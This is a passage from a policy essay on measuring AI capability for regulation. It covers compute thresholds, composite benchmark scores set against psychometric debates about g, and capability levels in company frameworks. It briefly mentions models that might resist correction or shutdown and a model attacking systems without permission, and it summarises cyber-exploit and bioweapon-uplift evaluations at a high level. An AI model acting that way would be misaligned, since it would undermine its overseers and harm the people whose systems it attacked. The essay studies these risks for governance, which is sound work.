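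The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. Its page on the expert panel, updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no alert or designation. In practice, classification seems to have been based on the operation count. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) nevertheless describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

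### Models that someone else has modified

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model.

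The Commission made the rule proportional because training a large model on a given amount of extra text takes more operations than training a small one on the same text. This treats large and small models alike, but it has a strange result for the largest models. The cutoff for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it and stay under the cutoff, although a new model trained with that many operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

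The Commission expects a model to change significantly when a modification uses more than one third of the model's original training compute, though it acknowledges that few modifications currently use that much. But a model can change a great deal with less. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3 further on problems and rewarding it for correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that this took one fifth as much compute as the original pre-training, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The one-third rule did not apply because DeepSeek was modifying its own model. An outside company that did the same to a published model would fall below the cutoff.

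The alternative is to measure the change directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing the original and modified models on the same tasks. Testers could compare the models' capability profiles, meaning how well each does in different areas, or compare their answers question by question. Comparing answers can reveal differences that a profile hides, since two models may both score 70 per cent while getting different questions wrong. A regulator could also detect a modification that makes a model expert in chemical weapons, or removes such knowledge, even if it used very little compute.

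This requires extensive testing, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, including the compute and data used in the modification. They want researchers to check first how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. They set no numerical threshold because they think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to divide paperwork between companies, but the Commission has little evidence that what models can do changes at that threshold.

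### The American states and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's SB 53 in treating 10^26 operations as conclusive, so a developer can dispute only the calculation. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Unlike the EU's count, it does not mention generating synthetic data, so the same model can have different counts under EU and California law.

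South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10^26. The science ministry has explained that, to be covered, a system above the threshold must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious, wide-ranging risk to life, safety or basic rights. A Korean developer above the threshold can therefore contest these other conditions. But a model below it is exempt however risky it is, as it would be in California. Llama 3.1 405B is well within the EU's presumption but falls under none of these four laws.

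### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's argument is partly practical. Developers can forecast compute before training, as the EU's legislators also noted, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies because compute is expensive. These advantages hold regardless of how closely compute tracks ability.

Compute is also verifiable in principle. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a developer rented, and for how long, without seeing the model. But regulators do not yet have much capacity to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims.

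The claim that matters most for reification is that compute correlates with ability. It rests on *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase compute along with data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article that broadly supports thresholds, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as when a self-driving car either crashes or does not. On either view, an official cannot tell from the operation count which abilities a model has.

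Critics doubt that even the general correlation will last. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that compute is a cost, which companies try to cut whether or not anyone regulates it. He contrasted this with rules based on a bank's size, since banks want to grow. He pointed to a Cohere model that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one eighteenth of the parameters. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, also in 2024, questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

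Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They accept that efficiency improves, but they expect gradual improvement and want regulators to use compute only to select models for closer examination. This is a good answer if regulators use compute that way, but it does not help a regulator who wants to infer a model's ability from its training compute. Evidence since 2024 has made that inference harder.

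### Why the correlation has weakened

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *The role of compute thresholds* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate has held since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, there have been four doublings, and an ability that took 10^25 operations then would now take about 6 × 10^23. Individual gains can be faster. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, with less than a tenth of the compute. A 30 per cent error in counting operations is very small compared with that difference.

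A regulator could deal with better algorithms by lowering the threshold from time to time. It is harder to deal with the fact that some operations now contribute much more to a model's capabilities than others, a problem Epoch AI described in a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so the total mostly measured one activity. Since then, companies have added *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering.

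Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. With this training and more time to think about each answer, o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 per cent, and 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, up from 50 per cent. Epoch thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely improved the scores. The compute figures are estimates because OpenAI has not published them, but DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero support the same conclusion. In 2025 the compute that companies used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That growth could not last long, because if reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one tenfold increase makes them equal.

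In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Most rules count only the student's training, so they miss the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. Counting the teacher's compute in full would create a new problem, because one teacher can have many students and each would then appear to have used an enormous amount of compute.

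Regulators must also decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its small model phi-4, and Epoch estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. Neither counts the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

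Finally, developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute longer before answering, or by giving it a web browser, a database or a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming in this way. None of this changes the amount of training compute, so two companies could offer products built on the same model, with the same score, even if one product is far more capable than the other.

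Unlike IQ, training compute is a count of real events, the operations performed during training, and two careful engineers should roughly agree on the total. An official reifies that total by treating it as an amount of ability. Adding pre-training operations to reasoning-training operations makes sense for measuring cost, because a chip takes about as long to perform either, but it doesn't make sense for measuring ability. Similarly, a school could not predict exam results by adding hours in class to hours with a private tutor.

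### Which legal use the evidence supports

The evidence supports using training compute to screen models. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute, even if compute is a poor guide to each model's capability. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability.

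A compute threshold can lead to a fuller examination, as Broward County's short test for gifted pupils did. But Broward tested every child, while a compute threshold misses models trained with too little compute to meet it. Regulators need another way to find those models, such as the number of users or the results of published tests. The EU can use its power of designation for this, if the Commission is willing to use it.

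The case for a presumption is weaker, and it depends on the threshold staying close to the amount of compute leading developers use. 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier when the EU chose it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably soon pass it, and they cannot all be among the most advanced. The Commission could keep the presumption fair by readily accepting good benchmark evidence and by no longer counting against a model how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

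Training compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies must file a report or publish a safety policy, because a mistake there does little harm and everyone benefits from a clear answer. It cannot establish how capable a model is. The least defensible use of a fixed threshold is to assume that every model below it lacks the capabilities that concern regulators. R1-Zero, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, including its extra training, which is less than half of the EU's threshold and one twenty-fifth of California's.

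## Choosing the quantity: a composite benchmark score

Regulators have to test a model to find out what it can do. Tests produce many results, but a regulatory trigger requires a single number, so someone has to combine them. The usual defence of a composite benchmark score is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in schoolchildren in 1904, and psychologists still disagree about what it means.

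### Spearman's general factor

Charles Spearman compared pupils' ranks in different subjects at an English preparatory school. Rank in classics correlated with rank in French at 0.83, with mathematics at 0.70 and even with music at 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Every correlation in his table was positive. Spearman concluded that a single general factor, g, contributed to all the subjects, alongside an ability specific to each.

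Each subject has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the general factor. If two subjects share nothing except that factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. A one-factor fit to Spearman's table gives classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65. Their product is 0.62, and the correlation Spearman observed was 0.63. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations in the table fairly well.

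*Factor analysis* finds such loadings, and *principal component analysis* is a closely related method. If we plot each pupil as a point, with one axis for each subject, the points form a long, thin cloud because marks rise together. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a pupil's position along it is a weighted sum of their marks. Factor analysis models only the variation the tests share, whereas principal component analysis summarises all the variation, including errors.

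Principal component analysis produces a first component from any data. With four unrelated tests, that component would still account for a quarter of the variation. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.59, it would account for 69 per cent.

### What can produce a large first factor

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. He made up test scores by throwing dice. In the model he developed from this, a mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 500. Any two tests will share about 250, so people who are strong in those elements will do well on both, and the tests will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analyst would find one strong general factor on which every test loads at about 0.71, although the correlations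 come only from the overlap between tests.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and strengthen each other as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what she reads, and she learns more words by reading. By adulthood the abilities correlate, and g summarises the result of that growth without having caused it.

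In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould based his charge of reification partly on this gap between a component and a cause. He imagined tracking his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle over ten years. All four would rise, so they would have a strong first component, but nobody would take it for a common cause. He also pointed out that the analyst chooses where to put the axes. In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated them so that each passed near one cluster of tests. He found several separate abilities and no g, and his solution fitted the correlations as well as the one with g.

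John Carroll, an American psychologist who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results, reviewed Gould's book in 1995 and thought Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. He saw a factor as a testable hypothesis about why scores on certain tests correlate. He answered the point about rotation by noting that Thurstone's separate abilities usually correlate with one another, so a second round of factor analysis brings g back at the top of a hierarchy, above eight or so broad abilities and many narrow ones.

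Carroll was right that g appears too regularly to be an accident of one analyst's axes. But his hierarchy does not rule out Thomson's explanation or van der Maas's, because both also predict positive correlations among all the tests. The explanation matters to a regulator because a mediocre general score is some evidence that a model is mediocre at finding software vulnerabilities if a single cause lies behind its abilities. If the abilities merely overlap, a developer can train that one skill hard and the general score will barely move.

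### The same pattern in language models

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted better than one. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor resembled intelligence or achievement (the result of more study). Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found the same year that three components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in models' results on standard benchmarks.

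The pattern has lasted in newer models. In late 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on their benchmark results, and the first component was again general performance. The second separated models that were good at long tasks with tools, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end. Two models with the same general score can therefore differ in how well they use tools, an ability the European Commission regards as potentially decisive for systemic risk.

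Stephen Jay Gould noted that his pet turtle's weight correlated with the price of Swiss cheese because both rose over time. Similarly, developers have trained larger models on more data nearly every year, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models released between 2023 and 2026. Unlike psychologists, AI researchers know a good deal about where the correlation comes from. But if it mostly reflects a model's release date and training budget, a composite score will be less useful to a regulator comparing two models that rival companies release in the same month.

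### The Joint Research Centre's score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer the most detailed plan for turning this pattern into a legal trigger in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They propose testing whether a model matches the most advanced models, rather than inferring high-impact capabilities from compute. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

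The researchers tested 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with ten options per question, and GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The researchers put the results on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, then took the first principal component as the composite score. A new model's score is 3.27 times its GPQA-diamond result, plus 2.60 times its MMLU-Pro result, plus 2.30 times its MATH-level-5 result, plus 1.98 times its HumanEval result, minus 5.25.

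The composite score uses benchmark results as fractions, so 73.5 per cent becomes 0.735. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.99, which the study uses as its example cutoff.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were less spread out, not because it is more important. Once the calculation allows for spread, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the score. A score of zero means only that a model is average for these 33, so DeepSeek-V3's score of 1.83 does not mean it is three and a half times as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 0.52. If the regulator added twenty weak models to the table, every score would change even though the models had not.

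| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24, below the EU cutoff |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25, above the EU cutoff |

A compute trigger and a benchmark trigger give opposite results for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. In this case the benchmark score fits the Act's definition better. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth of the 33 models and Llama thirteenth. About 85 per cent of the gap between their scores comes from the science and mathematics questions.

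#### What the first component measures

The first component accounts for 69 per cent of the variation, the second for 18 per cent and the third for 6 per cent. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the first "can be interpreted as the component describing 'general capabilities'". Brigham called this kind of step a naming fallacy when he withdrew his claims about the Army tests. All four benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions with answers a computer can check, so "skill at short technical questions" would describe the component just as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding two benchmarks of longer work, one on repairing real software and one on machine-learning engineering, but they leave both out of their worked example.

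Some of the data are plainly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, but at 8 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The error may come from the statistical estimates the researchers used to fill a few gaps in the table. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering.

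Across all 33 models, results on MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 correlate at about 0.60. Removing a single model, Llama 2 7B, raises the correlation to 0.79. Among the nine models at or above GPT-4o's score, the group a regulator would care about, the correlation is only about 0.41, though nine models are too few to prove much.

The researchers also checked how stable the ranking was, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors of around five percentage points to the results gave a tau of 0.91, which means that 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. Dropping any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93. With only two benchmarks left, the lowest value was 0.80. When the researchers calculated the weights from only three randomly chosen models, the ranking of all 33 had an average tau of 0.81 with the original.

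These results support using the composite score to rank models, but they are not evidence of a single underlying ability, because almost any average of four positively correlated tests would give a similar order. Dropping one technical test and keeping three others also cannot show how a model would rank on a different kind of work.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the example a proof of concept with "many known failures" and want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on the method. They write that nobody has fully demonstrated what the components mean, and that the populations of models and benchmarks are "volatile". They leave aside whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. They chose GPT-4o arbitrarily as the reference model and would leave that choice to the regulator.

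To save money, they suggest that a developer run MMLU-Pro first and skip further tests if the model scores below an illustrative threshold of 65 per cent. This suggestion deserves more caution than they give it, because it would exempt a specialised model with poor general knowledge but excellent programming skills before anyone had tested its programming.

They also offer a simpler version, an ordinary average of the four results, which they expect to be almost as accurate. An average has the further advantage that most people understand it is a summary, whereas "first principal component" sounds like a discovery about the model.

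### The Epoch index

The Joint Research Centre's method works best when every model takes the same tests. In practice companies publish results on different benchmarks, and according to Epoch AI most benchmarks stop distinguishing between new models within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests. Its equation is:

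expected result = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected result is 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark should get 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it should get 27 per cent.

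A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published results at once. This puts a model tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as one tested only on easy benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on some of both. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and runs some tests itself, because companies may publish only their best results. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version that gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and lets users compare two models directly.

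In Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano has a score of 138.81 and GPT-5 mini has 141.96. Nano solved 8 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while mini solved 19 per cent. A three-point increase at the bottom of the scale would reflect improvement on quite different questions, and the method does not guarantee that it would be an equally large gain in ability.

### Time horizons and the AGI score

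METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a number with more familiar units. It times skilled people on software tasks that take them from seconds to many hours, then gives the same tasks to a model. A model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The equation has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability.

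A horizon of five hours describes how a model performs on a particular collection of well-specified software tasks, at a success rate that would be unacceptable in most jobs. It does not mean that the model can do any five-hour job. The length also depends on who was timed, since a task that takes an expert two hours may take a newcomer a day.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a different approach with an "AGI score". They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They drew ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which includes Carroll's hierarchy. Each ability, such as mathematics, working memory, vision or speed, counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

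Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the equal weights in advance, so the total depends on their decision that speed and mathematics matter equally, but not on which other models are in the sample. They warn that the total can hide a serious gap, since a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia because it cannot store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability. The theory rests on correlations among people, nearly all of whom can form memories, so it offers no basis for adding up the abilities of a system that cannot.

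### Ranking models and measuring the distance between them

Scales differ in what people can conclude from their numbers. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one. Binet and Simon's scale was ordinal by their own account.

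These composite scores are useful for ranking models, at least when the gaps are large and the tests suit the purpose. Claiming that one model is much stronger than another requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that it is twice as capable requires a ratio scale.

The intervals that make the Epoch index look like an interval scale come from the logistic curve. If Epoch chose a different S-shaped curve that fitted the results about as well, the gaps between models would change but their order would stay much the same. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the index would only rank the models.

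A time horizon has a true zero and real units, but the units measure task length rather than capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next version, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one release added more capability than all previous AI progress. If capability instead rises by the same amount with each doubling, the release added about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between one minute and 293. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress then looks roughly like a straight line. This makes trends easier to compare, but it is not evidence that the logarithm is the true scale of capability.

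The same problem affects claims about acceleration. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024 and notes that METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about this time, and METR's collection combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate strong models more sharply. Either could make steady progress look faster.

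The index also combines companies whose models were improving at different rates. A pseudonymous blogger argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the speed-up in progress in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. A legislator who read the combined trend as the pace of AI progress in general would miss this difference.

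### A measure that avoids benchmarks

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and does not depend on a choice of exam questions. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

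Perplexity has real units, and researchers can measure it very precisely. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The two figures concern different companies and different quantities, and nobody has a formula for converting one into the other.

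Perplexity can also rank models differently from benchmarks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, so the measurement misses whatever that stage adds. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on that reply, gives an example. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3, with a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.876 against 0.902, but it scored lower on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, with 137 against 149. Anthropic adapted that version from Epoch AI's method and added many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

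Perplexity is not comparable between companies without further work. Developers calculate it per token, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a fixed limit because of how the company divides words.

### Amodei's waiting period

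A current proposal for American legislation depends on how much stronger one model is than another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. It suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

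To apply the word "significantly", a regulator must specify how large a difference counts. It could choose five points on the Epoch index, but five points might represent a large gain in one part of the scale and a small one in another. Choosing a doubling of the time horizon would be no better justified, and a new set of tasks could change which models qualified.

What the rule achieves would depend largely on the definition. Lifland's group estimates, with high uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate generously assumes the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to large jumps, a developer that improved its models in small steps might never have to wait.

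Anthropic's own experiment is sounder as measurement because it only requires ranking models, not measuring the distance between them. The company will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow.

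Even ranking models requires agreement on the tests and their weights. In the Joint Research Centre's table, o1-preview beats OpenAI's o3-mini on academic knowledge and science but loses badly on mathematics, so whether o3-mini advances the frontier depends on how the tests are weighted. For a rule about AI systems that build their successors, general capability is a proxy for how much a model speeds up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to track this separately from overall capability. A regulator could measure it in weeks of researchers' time saved on a fixed set of projects. That would be hard to do well, but a difference of three weeks would mean the same thing anywhere on the scale.

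## Choosing the quantity: capability levels set by judgement

A capability level starts from a specific harm, whereas officials can't tell from an operation count or a composite score which harm to worry about. The developer describes something disastrous that a model could help a person do, or could do unprompted, and then judges whether its latest model has the necessary skill.

### From a threat to a level

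OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, followed the usual steps. The company worried that criminals might use the model to break into well-defended computer systems, or that the model might attack such systems without permission. Its Preparedness Framework already contained a threshold for these abilities. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

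OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI feared that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser trial, it ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system trial, it gave an ordinary user account full control.

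OpenAI rated Astra Critical by weighing these results together, not by applying a formula. The threshold requires success against many critical systems, but the expert trials that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to others. That is plausible, because few programs are as heavily defended as browsers, but another panel might have asked to see an attack on a power company's network first.

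Because of this level, OpenAI isolated Astra's training more strictly, monitored all internal use of the model with tools, and at first offered the model's most advanced hacking skills only to a small group of testers.

Koessler and colleagues would derive capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use these. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation. Compute would still be used only to pick out models for examination, and the risk threshold would explain why the capability threshold is set where it is.

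To illustrate the derivation, suppose that 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.2 per cent. If a government will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a model may raise each person's chance by at most half, and testers can look for the level of skill at which it would do so. Under the same 0.1-point limit, the model could make each person six times as likely to succeed if only 20 people try, but could raise each person's chance by only 5 per cent if 2,000 try.

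Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds for now. They observed in 2024 that companies did not seem to have decided how much risk they would accept. Nobody has attached a probability to a level such as "Critical", although it looks like a point on a scale of danger.

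### What the companies changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rewrote their frameworks in 2025 or 2026, changing what a level commits them to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards named after laboratory biosafety levels. Under an early version, the company could release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not meet that condition. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and regular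 Risk Reports. The ASLs now appear in an appendix.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the rewrite's roadmap and Risk Reports but points out that they still rest largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI would rather a company were honest about its constraints than kept commitments on paper that it would not follow, but it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

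In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its scale to two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new routes. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still testing Astra, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a further revision to cover training as well as release.

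Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and, below them, alert thresholds, which are test results that should give warning before a model reaches a level. Passing an alert threshold prompts more testing but does not classify the model. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cybersecurity, but the company judged that it had not reached the level itself. The third version of the company's framework, in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and a section on models that might resist being corrected or shut down by their operators.

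The companies also disagree about which harms deserve a level. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework five months before DeepMind added manipulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic left cybersecurity out of the core threats in its August 2026 report. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity. A legislator who relies on company levels therefore also lets the companies choose which harms are covered.

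### Levels that companies could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The threshold for needing ASL-3 was that a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. A good plan may never become a weapon, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic did not say that it had, but could no longer confidently rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

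OpenAI did the same in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it met the threshold.

Both companies acted sensibly, since waiting for proof could have meant releasing a dangerous model without protection. But when people shorten "we cannot rule it out" to "this is an ASL-3 model", a statement about the limits of the tests sounds like a fact about the model, although an ASL is a set of safeguards. Goddard's classes similarly turned test results into kinds of people. Someone who sees "High" beside GPT-5.3-Codex and "Critical" beside Astra could easily take them for two measurements on one scale, when "High" was a precaution and "Critical" was a finding.

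On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it tightened its controls at once. It did not say that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, after more tests. A record that separates the precaution from the finding in this way is more useful to a regulator than the label alone.

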